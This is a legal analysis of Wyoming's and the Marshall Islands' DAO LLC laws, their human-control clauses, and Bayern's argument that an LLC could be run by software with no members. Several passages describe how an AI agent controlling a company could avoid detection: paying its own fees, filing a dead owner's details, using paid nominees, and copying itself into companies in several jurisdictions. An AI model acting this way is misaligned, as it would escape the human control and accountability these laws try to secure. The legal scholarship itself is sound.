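# Wyoming's DAO LLC law and the question of companies run by software without human members

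## DAOs, limited liability companies and Wyoming's 2021 law

In 2021 the US state of Wyoming passed a law that lets a company register as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) and leave its management to programs on a blockchain. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite this law, and a similar one that the Marshall Islands passed in 2022, as proof that an AI system could already own property and run a business with no human in it. Whether they are right depends on the wording of the statutes and on how ordinary company law treats a company without owners. People also disagree about whether the law should allow this.

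The Wyoming law builds on the limited liability company, or LLC, a form that Wyoming introduced in 1977. To create an LLC, someone files a short public document, the articles of organization, with the state. The LLC can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners, called members, may be people or other companies, and they are normally not liable for its debts. A private contract between them, the operating agreement, sets most of the internal rules.

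The founders of a DAO put its money under the control of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract carries out set actions, such as moving funds, when set conditions are met. Participants usually vote with tokens, digital units that they can buy and sell. The law firm Proskauer, in *With New DAO Law on the Books, Utah Joins Race with Wyoming* (2023), compares a fully automated DAO to a vending machine that orders its own stock, and adds that most real DAOs still have people doing useful peripheral work.

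A DAO does not have to be registered anywhere, and without registration its members may be personally liable for its debts. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners whether or not they meant to be, and each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts. In March 2023 a federal court there ruled that token holders in the bZx DAO, a trading and lending service, could count as partners and so owe damages for a phishing attack that led to the loss of users' cryptocurrency. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* says this was apparently the first such ruling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) describes a second, from November 2024. A company appearing for Lido, a large cryptocurrency service, argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management". Judge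 Vince Chhabria pointed to its votes, its treasury and its more than 70 employees, and let the claim proceed against Lido and three venture capital firms that had allegedly taken part in governing it. Both rulings came before any trial of the facts.

### What the 2021 act provided

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) took effect on 1 July 2021. It supplements the state's ordinary LLC act, which still applies wherever the new chapter has no contrary rule. An LLC became a DAO by stating in its articles that it was one. It also had to include a prescribed warning that members might have fewer rights than in other LLCs, and to put "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC" in its name.

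The articles could then define the company as member managed or algorithmically managed. If they did neither, the law presumed member management. The act vested management in the members of a member managed DAO and in the smart contract of an algorithmically managed one, "unless otherwise provided in the articles of organization or operating agreement". The claim that Wyoming lets software run a company rests on this provision, which is only a default rule. The act also never defined "algorithmically managed". The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's staff summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021), refers to companies run through smart contracts "in whole or in part". A company whose members vote on everything and let a program count the votes could perhaps call itself algorithmically managed as easily as one that holds no votes.

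Both types of DAO LLC had to have at least one member at formation, but the person who filed the articles did not need to be that member. The 2021 text did not require a human to control the company. The legislature added a clause on human control in 2022.

The articles also had to give a public identifier, in practice a blockchain address, for any smart contract that the company used directly to manage or operate itself. Whenever the contracts changed, the company had to amend its articles. An algorithmically managed DAO could form only if its contracts "are able to be updated, modified or otherwise upgraded". Many smart contracts are immutable, meaning that nobody can alter them once they are on the blockchain. The 2021 act therefore excluded companies governed by such contracts, which would be the clearest case of a business that no one can control. But the act did not specify who must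 be able to make the changes, and its wording does not prevent one program from holding the power to update another.

Where the company's documents conflicted, the articles overrode the operating agreement and the smart contract overrode the articles. The exceptions were the company's election to be a DAO, the notice and name that went with it, the required contents of the articles, and the public identifier. So if the articles promised members a yearly payment and the code paid them nothing, the code would override the articles, at least on a literal reading of the law.

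The law gave members few other protections. Members of an ordinary Wyoming LLC owe the company and each other fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. In a DAO LLC, they owed only the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing unless the articles or operating agreement created fiduciary duties. They could not demand records that were already available on an open blockchain, and they could withdraw only on the terms in the company's documents or code.

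The act listed several events that would dissolve a DAO LLC, including an order of the secretary of state if the company no longer served a lawful purpose. The most unusual was a year in which the company neither approved a proposal nor took any action. The act did not define an action, so a smart contract that paid a bill every month would presumably have satisfied the rule, even if no person was overseeing it.

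### Who owns an algorithmically managed DAO?

The bill's drafters noticed that ownership was a problem. In an early working draft, the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021), a staff comment suggests that the sponsoring committee consider "whether an entity can have a membership interest in an algorithmically-managed DAO". The draft defined a membership interest as a member's ownership share in a *member-managed* DAO. The Legislature enacted that definition, adding only a sentence on when an interest may count as a digital security or consumer asset.

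An algorithmically managed DAO had to have a member, but the supplement did not define any interest for that member to hold. It measured a majority of members by membership interests, and its default voting rules and its provision for dissolving the company by vote covered only member managed DAOs. This member was probably an ordinary LLC member whom the drafters failed to describe, since the ordinary LLC act fills any gaps in the supplement and counts a majority by number of members in any LLC formed since July 2010. The gaps could also be read as allowing a company that software runs and nobody owns, but that reading is less likely.

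Judging by the final text, two other staff comments had more effect. Staff asked how a member would leave an algorithmically managed DAO if its documents had no terms for leaving, since the draft's fallback, a majority vote, applied only to member managed DAOs. The enacted version dropped the fallback. Staff also asked whether giving code priority over the articles would authorize a smart contract to violate them, and the enacted version added the exceptions described above.

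### Smart contracts and AI agents

In the act, "algorithmically managed" referred to management by smart contracts, which are much simpler than an AI manager. The act defined a smart contract as an automated transaction, made of code, that "executes the terms of an agreement" when specified conditions occur or fail to occur. Such a program can do only what its programmers wrote into it, and it cannot start itself. In *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster* (2021), an attack on the bill published shortly before it became law, the crypto lawyer Gabriel Shapiro and the law student Sydney Abualy called smart contracts "passive scripts that humans must call". Members make a decision by sending signed messages containing their votes. The network's computers then run the program, which adds up the votes and releases the money.

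An AI agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that agents already organize live events and complete long software tasks, making countless decisions that no human conceives of or reviews. In 2021, Shapiro and Abualy reasonably thought that algorithms could not govern anything until autonomous AIs like those in science fiction had evolved, but that no longer holds.

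Connecting an AI agent to a DAO takes little work. A blockchain account is controlled by whoever holds its private key, a secret number used to sign messages. The smart contract checks the signature but cannot check who or what produced it. If someone gives an AI agent the key to an account with authority over a DAO's contract, the agent can propose payments, cast votes or move the treasury, within whatever limits the code sets, and the contract will execute its messages exactly as it would a person's. Under the wording of the 2021 act, the manager would still be the smart contract and the agent would only operate it, but in practice the agent would be running the company.

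Arbel and colleagues propose a type of company that works in much the same way. Its human owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, and whatever the manager does with the certificate binds the company. Their proposal requires identifiable human owners, but the 2021 act required only a member, and a member can be another company.

### The case for the act and the objections to it

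In CoinDesk's *State Lawmaker Explains Wyoming's Newly Passed DAO LLC Law* (2021), Chris Rothfuss, a state senator and co-chair of the committee behind the bill, said the act was meant to provide legal clarity before a court had to decide the matter. Supporters added that registration would protect DAOs from lawsuits treating them as general partnerships. Rothfuss conceded that a technically skilled contract lawyer could already have achieved the same result, and claimed only that the act made it easier and cheaper. He also said the LLC might not be the best form for DAOs in the long run.

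Shapiro and Abualy, who criticized the Wyoming bill, noted that several DAOs were already operating as ordinary Delaware LLCs, with operating agreements that told members to use a smart contract for holding funds and voting. They saw each of the bill's special rules as a disadvantage by comparison. In their view, publishing the contract's address put security and privacy at risk, and the one-year rule could harm people who didn't know about it. They also objected that the meaning of "algorithmic management" was unclear and that a DAO LLC could not hire professional managers.

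Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. The act let the articles or operating agreement change who manages the company, so it is far from clear that the act ruled out hired managers. The two also feared that judges might refuse to recognize DAOs formed as ordinary LLCs, but the chapter expressly left the law unchanged for companies outside it. They made a stronger point about a problem that the bill ignored and the act did not fix. Some DAOs let a member leave at any time with a proportionate share of the treasury. Under LLC law, members who take money out at the expense of the company's creditors may be personally liable to those creditors, which undermines the protection that the LLC was supposed to provide.

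The exclusion of unchangeable contracts drew the most technical objection. LexDAO (2022), an association of lawyers and engineers who build DAOs, wrote to the Wyoming committee that many DAOs use unchangeable contracts for security. Upgrades can introduce errors. When the lending service Compound changed its contracts in September 2021, a flaw in the new version led to a loss of about $50 million. LexDAO added that specialist firms publish well-researched contracts for others to reuse, and that the rule excluded any DAO built on an unchangeable one. It also objected to the duty to refile the articles after each change of code. The law firm Frost Brown Todd agreed that this duty could be onerous but saw a reason for it, since outsiders need to be able to find the code if it overrides the articles.

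By contrast, Kyle Conway, a legal commentator quoted in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition* (Blaszczyk, 2024), praised the upgrade rule for keeping "uncontrollable DAOs" out of a state's economy. LexDAO's security argument is a good one for a DAO with attentive members, but it is much less reassuring for a company that has none, because immutable code would remove the last way of correcting it. Shapiro and Abualy had suggested an arrangement that would meet both concerns, in which the operating agreement names the smart contract the company uses and the members can amend the agreement to name a different one. The code would stay fixed and people could still abandon it, but only if the company has members.

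Academic lawyers argued about competition between states. Lynn LoPucki predicted in 2018 that states would offer ever laxer rules to win fees from companies run by algorithms, until no meaningful regulation was left. Blaszczyk replies that states have no reason to compete this way, because the ordinary LLC is already laxer than the DAO LLC. Delaware lets members waive fiduciary duties and write almost any system of governance into the operating agreement, and some scholars think that an ordinary LLC can even exist without members. The DAO statutes of Wyoming and its imitators add formalities and reduce freedom. Even Aaron Wright, a scholar who welcomed such laws, said they clarified something that was already permitted, while Edmund Schuster called them a branding exercise.

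The numbers fit this view but do not prove it. Blaszczyk reports several hundred DAO LLCs in Wyoming, when one online directory listed more than 19,000 DAOs worldwide. Many of the rest had not registered anywhere, so the gap does not show that organizers preferred Delaware. Blaszczyk accepts that the question needs a proper quantitative study. The reply to LoPucki also implies that if ordinary LLC law is the more permissive of the two, repealing Wyoming's act would not help anyone worried about companies run by software.

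### American CryptoFed DAO

The first company to register under the act was American CryptoFed DAO, which filed its articles on the day the law took effect. It planned a monetary system without inflation, deflation or transaction costs, based on two tokens, Ducat for payments and Locke for voting. The company's announcement (American CryptoFed DAO, 2021) included congratulations from Wyoming's secretary of state. In it, chief executive Marian Orr predicted that her role would eventually disappear as the token holders took over all decisions.

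In September 2021 the company applied to register both tokens with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments, but maintained that they were not securities. The SEC began proceedings against one filing that November and against the other a year later. In the SEC's *Initial Decision* (2023), administrative judge Carol Fox Foelak suspended the second filing because it lacked required information, most importantly audited accounts. She also found that the SEC had not proven its charge that the company made misleading statements about whether the tokens were securities.

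The hearing gave an unflattering picture of how a DAO LLC operated. The company explained the missing details about its executives by saying that, as a DAO, it had no hierarchy, directors or management. Yet two of its organizers, Scott Moeller and Xiaomeng Zhou, represented it and called themselves officers for the purpose of the filings only. Moeller told his questioners more than sixty times to "talk to Zhou". Some eighteen months after registering as Wyoming's first DAO, the company was still "brainstorming" which blockchain to use. Shapiro and Abualy had complained that the bill would let an LLC call itself a DAO without using a blockchain at all, as this company was doing. SEC enforcement staff (2023) later argued that the company's filing misleadingly described it as operating as a DAO.

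The company asked for a review of the decision. Meanwhile, in testimony to Wyoming's blockchain committee, American CryptoFed DAO (2024) said it had tried for three years, without success, to find a way to issue tokens that complied with the state's securities act, and asked the committee to amend the act. The federal case ended on 2 February 2026. In the SEC's *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2026), the commissioners cited the changes in crypto regulation since 2021, allowed the company to withdraw both filings, and dismissed both proceedings as moot. They took no position on whether the tokens were securities and did not need to decide who is responsible for a company that claims to have no management.

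## Human control in Wyoming's 2022 amendment and the Marshall Islands law

The version of Wyoming's law described so far was in force for less than a year. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022), which took effect as soon as it became law, abolished the separate category of algorithmically managed DAOs and repealed the text that allowed a smart contract alone to manage a company. It also made the loss of human control a ground for dissolving a company.

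UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026), which includes a legal review that a consultant prepared for the United Nations' commission on trade law, describes Wyoming's DAO LLC using the outdated 2021 wording. Its description still includes the algorithmically managed type and omits the human-control clause.

### What the 2022 act changed

Under the 2021 act, founders could simply label their company algorithmically managed. *Section 17-31-104* of the Wyoming Statutes (2022) requires the articles to establish how the members will manage the DAO, "including to what extent the management will be conducted algorithmically". According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, DAOs are no longer classed as either member managed or algorithmically managed but may vary in how far code manages them.

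The act now vests management in the members, or in the members and the smart contracts together, so code can no longer manage a company alone. The legislature also removed the phrase "unless otherwise provided", which had let founders replace the 2021 rule with one of their own. But the act sets no minimum for what the members must do. Articles that leave every daily decision to code and give the members only the power to replace that code would probably comply.

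Proskauer describes the 2022 amendment as walking back the original law and suggests that concern about liability was a reason. When owners abuse a company, a court can sometimes set limited liability aside and hold them personally liable. If the only manager is a program, the court might find no responsible party that can be held liable. Tennessee's 2022 statute is closer to Wyoming's original law. Proskauer says it allows "smart-contract managed" organizations and has no human-control clause, so it would support the view that American law already accepts management by code alone better than Wyoming's law does.

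The 2021 rule on upgrades covered only algorithmically managed DAOs. Under the 2022 amendment, every smart contract that any DAO LLC uses must be "capable of being updated, modified or otherwise upgraded". LexDAO's objection to excluding unchangeable code therefore applies to far more companies. Read literally, the rule even covers a contract that belongs to someone else, such as an exchange where the DAO trades tokens. The legislature again did not specify who must hold the power to upgrade.

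The act also fixed the gap in ownership by making a membership interest an ownership right in any DAO LLC. If the company's documents don't cover membership, anyone who acquires a token or other property with voting or economic rights becomes a member, and remains one until they have given up all of it. The legislature also repealed the default quorum, and a majority now means more than half of all interests eligible to vote, unless the documents set another figure. If most of a DAO's token holders have stopped participating, the rest may be unable to close it by a vote.

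A smart contract can now be any code that relies on a blockchain and acts when specified conditions occur, even if it does not execute the terms of an agreement. An AI agent that signs blockchain transactions might loosely fit this description, although "specified conditions" suggests rules written beforehand, and an agent does not choose its next step that way. Even if a court accepted an agent as a smart contract, the agent would have to share management with the members.

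The 2022 amendment allows an operating agreement to be a smart contract. But the legislature kept the 2021 ranking, which places code above the articles and the articles above the operating agreement. An operating agreement written in code therefore seems to rank both first and last.

### The human-control clause

In the Wyoming Statutes (2026), *§ 17-31-114* lists the events that dissolve a DAO LLC. The 2022 act added two of these events. A DAO LLC dissolves when all its members have withdrawn, or when it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company.

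These overlap only in part. A DAO LLC whose only member is another company with no human behind it still has a member, so only the control clause applies. If a sole human member dies, it is doubtful whether that person has "withdrawn" in the statutory sense, but nobody controls the company until an heir or executor takes over.

The 2022 act also changed who can enforce the list of dissolution events. The legislature removed the secretary of state's order from the lawful-purpose clause and added the human-control test to that clause. Any interested party may now petition a court, which must order dissolution if it finds that one of the listed events has occurred.

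The amendment also requires the secretary of state to dissolve a new DAO LLC that does not supply the public identifier of its smart contract within thirty days. The secretary has no such clear duty when a DAO has no human in control, and the human-control clause provides no way to act. The amendment did extend to DAOs some of the secretary's powers under the ordinary LLC law, and these may provide one.

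Under the clause, losing human control is a reason to end the company, but somebody has to raise it. The clause carries no fine and does not invalidate anything the company has done, including any contracts an AI agent signed on its behalf.

### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands first admitted DAOs through its non-profit law. In November 2021 its parliament, the Nitijela, passed the *Non-Profit Entities (Amendment) Act 2021*, which let an LLC qualify as a non-profit and put its internal rules in a smart contract. A non-profit LLC needed no directors, and its records could list members by blockchain identifier instead of name. The act required records of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control an entity, only from corporations. *A New Frontier for DAOs* (2022), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, dates the country's official recognition of DAOs to February 2022.

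The Nitijela's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* followed on 25 November 2022. It is a general statute for DAOs, open to profit-making companies too, and it borrows heavily from both versions of Wyoming's law. It uses the management clause that Wyoming had dropped earlier that year, which gives management of an algorithmically managed DAO to the smart contract unless the company's documents provide otherwise. Its rules on who counts as a member match Wyoming's 2022 text.

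The human-control clause has been in the Marshall Islands act since 2022, before the 2023 amendment. It uses the same words as Wyoming's but keeps the official's role, which Wyoming removed. A DAO LLC dissolves "by order of the Registrar" if it no longer has a lawful purpose or no natural person controls it. UNCITRAL calls this "a clear legal backstop against fully autonomous or ownerless structures". That fairly describes the Registrar's power, but on a literal reading a company without human control continues to exist until the Registrar orders its dissolution.

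The Marshall Islands act omits two of Wyoming's other safeguards, the requirement that smart contracts be upgradable and the dissolution of companies after a year of inactivity. But it reverses Wyoming's ranking of texts, so the certificate of formation (the local equivalent of articles) and the LLC agreement override any conflicting code. If the LLC agreement limits payments to $10,000 and the smart contract pays out $50,000, the payment breaches the company's rules in the Marshall Islands but probably complies with them in Wyoming, where the code prevails. Neither ranking gives anyone the technical means to stop the transfer.

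The largest difference is that a DAO LLC in the Marshall Islands must name somebody. At formation and every year afterward, it must send the Registrar each beneficial owner's full name, date of birth, address, passport number and associated blockchain accounts. Everyone else can stay anonymous. The consolidated *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* sets the threshold for beneficial ownership at 25% of the membership interests or voting rights. If no member holds that much, the company must identify whoever has "actual, effective, or sufficient responsibility or control".

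The Nitijela's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (Amendment) Act, 2023* did not change the human-control clause but made private enforcement harder. Under the 2022 act, an interested party could petition a court once any dissolving event had occurred. Now the petitioner must first determine that "further efforts are futile", and the court must agree. The amendment does not say which efforts it means, but they are presumably attempts to fix the problem. It also removed the penalties for false ownership reports, which had been as high as $500 a day and two years in prison, and left sanctions to regulations. The RMI Courts' *Selected Regulations*, an unofficial collection, lists a set of DAO regulations from 2024.

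### MIDAO and the number of registrations

Anyone who wants to form a DAO LLC in the Marshall Islands must go through a private company, MIDAO Directory Services. According to CoinDesk's *Marshall Islands Further Strengthen's Law That Made DAOs Legal Entities* (2023), its chief executive, Adam Miller, wrote the 2023 amendment with David Paul, a member of parliament. MIDAO works as an extension of the registrar's office, and founders must hire it as their registered agent, the local representative who accepts legal papers for a company. According to Decential's *Adam Miller Says DAOs Are Like Ships*, MIDAO signed an agreement with the government to be the sole provider of these companies.

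The amendment that parliament passed left the definition of "registered agent" to regulations, but the consolidated text names MIDAO in the definition and gives its postal address in Majuro, the capital. Company statutes do not usually name a single supplier in their definitions, and MIDAO also helped to draft this law.

Both registers are small. *DAO meets cooperative* (2021), a blog post by an adviser to DAOs, counted 51 DAO LLCs in Wyoming by 30 July 2021, a month after registration opened. In July 2022 Wyoming had more registrations than Vermont or Tennessee, according to Kramer Levin's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO*, but none of the best-known DAOs was among them, and the law firm could not tell how many were active. Blaszczyk's figure of several hundred dates from 2024. CoinDesk reported almost 100 DAOs in the Marshall Islands by October 2023, counting from 2021 and so including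 the early non-profits.

The table sets the three regimes side by side.

| | Wyoming, 2021 act | Wyoming since 2022 | Marshall Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum members | One at formation | One at formation; the company dissolves when all have withdrawn | One at formation; the company dissolves when all have resigned |
| Manager | Members, or the smart contract if algorithmically managed, unless the documents provide otherwise | Members, or members and smart contracts together | Members, or the smart contract if algorithmically managed, unless the documents provide otherwise |
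| Which text prevails | Smart contract over articles, with some exceptions; articles over operating agreement | Same as in 2021 | Certificate of formation and LLC agreement over smart contract |
| Who is identified | Registered agent; the articles need not name a member | Same as in 2021 | Registered agent; beneficial owners, in reports to the Registrar |
| Who can act when human control ends | Nobody on that ground | Any interested party, through a court | The Registrar, by order; an interested party, through a court, if further efforts are futile |

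### What "control" might require

Neither Wyoming nor the Marshall Islands defines "control" for this clause. A strict reading would require that some individual be able to direct the company, which would defeat the purpose of a DAO. If a thousand people hold equal votes, none of them controls the company alone, so it would have to dissolve as soon as it became properly decentralized. By contrast, under a model law by COALA, a group that works on law for blockchain organizations, a smart contract that one account ultimately controls does not qualify as a DAO, according to UNCITRAL. The sensible reading is that "at least one" natural person includes many people acting together.

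It is harder to say what those people must be able to do. Suppose a woman registers a DAO LLC, remains its only member, gives an AI agent the sole key to its treasury, and never checks on it. She has control if that means owning the company, but not if it means making the decisions. The second reading would also rule out passive owners who hire managers, and it seems unlikely that legislators wanted to dissolve their companies. In company law, control usually means the power to direct a business, whether or not anyone uses it. By that definition, she has control if she can still stop or replace the agent.

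Which text takes precedence affects the outcome here. In the Marshall Islands, her rights under the LLC agreement override the code, so she keeps a legal power to dismiss the agent even if the smart contract accepts only the agent's key. She may be unable to enforce that power, and a court would have to decide whether a right she has no technical means to exercise counts as control. In Wyoming, if the code gives her no vote, she could lack the legal right as well. The rule that every smart contract must be upgradable helps her only if she, or someone who answers to her, can make the upgrade.

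The words "no longer" raise a further difficulty, because they describe a company that once had a human in control and then lost that person. A lawyer defending a company that software had controlled from its first day would certainly argue that the clause does not apply to it. A judge would probably reject this argument because the purpose of the clause is obvious.

Other legislatures have tried to make the human easier to identify. The Bahamas' *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026* defines the term "designated natural person" and ties it to a DAO's "responsible person". Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates, requires each DAO association to have a council with duties of care and good faith. A court can check whether a person holds a named position much more easily than it can judge who is really in charge.

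Wyoming's next DAO law, in effect since July 2024, lets a DAO with at least 100 members become a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association instead of an LLC. The association may make profits but must generally spend them on its nonprofit purpose. If membership falls below 100, it may be dissolved under *§ 17-32-114* of the Wyoming Statutes (2026), unless it still qualifies as an ordinary nonprofit association.

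### Who would notice

Wyoming officials may well not know if a DAO LLC has no human members. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021), a guide for founders, lists what a DAO must add to its articles, and the list does not include members' names. After that, the company must file an annual report, pay a fee (usually $60), and keep a registered agent in the state. An AI agent with access to the treasury could arrange to pay for all of this. The blockchain would show an active company, so the one-year inactivity rule would not apply.

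That leaves the interested parties, whom the act does not define. Members would have the strongest claim to be interested parties, but the most important case is a company whose members are gone. Creditors could presumably petition too, though a creditor who gets paid on time has little reason to. The most likely petitioner is someone who wants the company's money, such as the heir of a dead founder or a customer in a dispute with the company. A solvent company that avoids disputes could therefore last for years without a human in control.

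The Marshall Islands has a better chance of noticing a company with no human behind it because it requires an annual ownership report. Such a company would have to skip the report or file a false one. An AI agent might resubmit a dead owner's details, but the act requires the number of an unexpired passport, so this would work only until the passport expired. A living person who lends a name for a fee is harder to detect. The report would then show that a human exists and is willing to sign, but not that the human controls the company.

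In practice, the Registrar would also depend on MIDAO, which handles the registrations and is the company's required point of contact. MIDAO is better placed than anyone in Wyoming to notice that an owner has stopped responding. But its income comes from DAO LLCs, and it would lose a customer each time it reported one.

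## Whether an LLC can exist with an AI agent in charge and no members

The human-control clause applies only to DAO LLCs. The best-known legal argument for a company run by software relies on ordinary LLC law, which has no such clause. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, made the argument seven years before Wyoming's DAO act, in an essay on Bitcoin and "independently wealthy software". Bayern (2014) suggested that an LLC with no members would suit software that already operates on its own.

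### Bayern's four steps

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) describes a method for creating an LLC that an autonomous system directs and nobody owns. A founder forms an LLC as its only member and has it adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as the system decides. The founder then transfers to the company the equipment the system runs on and any intellectual property in the system, and finally withdraws as a member.

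The method relies on the company's operating agreement, a contract that can provide, for example, that the company will buy stock whenever the price falls below $100. Nobody doubts that the resulting purchase is the company's own. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that an agreement can equally give legal effect to whatever a program decides, as long as others can observe the decision. The program does not need to be intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is a business of vending machines that take Bitcoin. The business would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

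None of this makes the software a legal person. The company owns the money, makes the contracts and answers lawsuits, and after the third step it also owns the software. Bayern concedes in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that a robot formally cannot buy a house, but argues that in practice a robot that directs a company can have the company buy the house, and no human has to approve the purchase.

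The first three steps are fairly safe. One-member LLCs are routine, although lawyers once saw the one-member company as a loophole. An LLC can certainly own software. Bayern argues that an agreement to do whatever a program decides is not too vague to enforce, because courts enforce much vaguer agreements and the founder can make this one as precise as necessary. Most of the dispute is about the last step, when the founder leaves.

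### Survival without members

Wyoming's ordinary LLC act appears to limit how long an LLC can exist without members. The act is based on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The Wyoming Legislature's *Dissolution and Winding Up* contains the same rule, and Counsel Stack's *Events causing dissolution* (2026) shows that it is still in force.

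Bayern argues that dissolution after 90 days without members is only a default rule. The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and this rule is not among them. The official comment also describes the grounds for dissolution as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by the state. A founder could therefore write an agreement under which the company continues without members for ten years, or forever. Since Wyoming copied the provision, the same reasoning probably applies there. A judge might still resist it, because the 90 days seem intended as time to find a successor after a sole owner dies or leaves, and a company designed never to have members is a very different case.

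Bayern also points out that a dissolved LLC still exists while someone winds it up by paying its debts, selling its property and distributing what is left. This can take years, non-members can do it, and Bayern thinks an algorithm could direct it. But this is a much weaker answer, because in Wyoming a dissolved company may keep its business going only for "a reasonable time", and the act gives the job of winding up first to the last member's legal representative.

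Bayern also describes a way to avoid the 90-day rule. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that leaves decisions to the software. A becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so the 90-day period never starts. If B needs a decision from its member, A makes it by consulting the software, as A's operating agreement requires. Corporate statutes restrict similar arrangements by denying votes to shares that a corporation effectively holds in itself. Bayern found no such restriction in the typical LLC statute, and he notes that neither company would need to vote anyway.

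These methods would be usable even if only one state accepted them, because courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. A founder could form the company in the most permissive state and do business in the others.

### Scherer's objection

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several critiques of the idea that an AI agent could run an LLC with no members, thinks both the statutes and the courts would prevent it. According to Bayern, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relies heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so on this reading a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Scherer also sees the words "his or her" in the New York provision on managers as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in ultimate control. He expects courts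 to reject a company run by a robot as absurd even if the literal wording allowed it.

Bayern's argument about definitions is stronger. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute describes situations in which a company with no members does not dissolve. The pronouns are weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Virginia lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding a member. Lawyers use this kind of provision for "shelf" companies, which they register in advance and keep until a client needs one.

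However, shelf companies only partly support Bayern's argument. They show that legislatures accept an LLC with no members while it waits for its first owner, but Bayern acknowledges that a company run by software after its owner has left for good is different.

On absurdity, Bayern asks what a court would do. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover who is behind the company and sue. It would be unfair to return the house to a seller who has already been paid, and it is hard to see which of the neighbors' legal rights the robot has violated. This is a good reason to expect that courts would leave past transactions alone, but a weaker reason to expect that they would let the company continue. A judge could uphold the purchase, find that the company had dissolved, and leave the house to be sold in the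 ordinary winding up.

Even if courts sided with Scherer, someone would have to discover that an LLC had no members. Operating agreements are private, and Arbel and colleagues note that many states do not require LLCs to disclose their owners. Bayern adds that a dishonest founder could name a false member. That may well be true, but it shows only that a memberless LLC might escape notice, not that it is lawful.

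### LoPucki and the papers of 2026

Lynn LoPucki accepts Bayern's legal argument and is alarmed by it. LoPucki writes in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that Bayern "demonstrated" that anyone can confer legal personhood on an algorithm by putting it in control of an LLC. Yampolskiy's *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes LoPucki's reasons for concern at length. A government can deter an ordinary company by threatening to jail the people who control it, but a company controlled only by software has nobody to jail. Software can also copy itself into new companies, which in some places take an hour and $70 to form. If copies run companies in three countries, a court that closes one does not affect the other two.

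The copying LoPucki describes limits what any single statute, including Wyoming's, can achieve, but only if Bayern is right about the law in at least one jurisdiction. If every court followed Scherer, software could still run companies illegally or through compliant humans, but it could not gain a lasting company of its own through a memberless LLC.

Others have made more cautious versions of Bayern's claim. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, and co-authors claimed that several states have no rule that clearly stops an AI agent from running a company by itself. The word "clearly" matters because a statute can fail to forbid something that no court has approved. Nay later recalled the essay in a piece written with Delaware's secretary of state (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez 2026).

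Some recent papers that seem to contradict Bayern are mostly compatible with his argument. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the Wyoming and Marshall Islands statutes recognize the organization, not any autonomous system inside it. This usefully corrects accounts like that of the law professor Carla Reyes, who cites Wyoming's 2021 law and Tennessee's 2022 law as steps towards legal personhood for software with very little human oversight. But Bayern never claimed that the law would recognize the software itself. His method needs only a legally recognized company and an agreement that specifies whom, or what, the company must follow.

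Brensing (2026) takes the position that an AI cannot be a legal person under current law. Brensing therefore proposes a limited company as the AI's proxy, and is developing a pilot with companies in the European Union. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) also requires an existing natural or legal person as the founder in its first step, so an AI agent cannot fill that role. But an LLC is a legal person, so once one human has set up a company run by software, that company could found the next one. Human participation might therefore be needed only once.

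Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes them as barring courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognizing AI, animals or nature as legal persons. These laws would probably not apply to Bayern's company, because a court would be asked to recognize only the LLC, not the AI running it.

Bayern himself has become more doubtful about whether people should want such arrangements. *Trusting organizational law* (Bayern, 2025) argues that in developed countries, governing by algorithm will usually cost more than choosing a third party and trusting it, and that governing solely by algorithm is more complicated than it appears. These doubts are about usefulness and don't change his reading of the LLC statutes.

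### One resignation under four laws

Suppose an AI agent holds the only key to $1 million that belongs to a company. The company's sole member, Dana, resigns on 1 January. The company has no debts. Its documents allow her to resign but do not cover what happens afterward.

If this is an ordinary Wyoming LLC, nothing happens at first. The company dissolves automatically around the start of April, without a court order, unless someone joins as a member before then. Once dissolved, it exists only to be wound up, which Dana's legal representative may do. If the representative fails to act, whoever holds a majority of the rights to the company's distributions may appoint someone, and any holder of such rights can eventually ask a court to step in. Dana will normally have kept those rights when she resigned. The act gives any surplus first to people who are owed contributions and then to current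 and former members. Dana is first in line, so by default the $1 million goes back to her.

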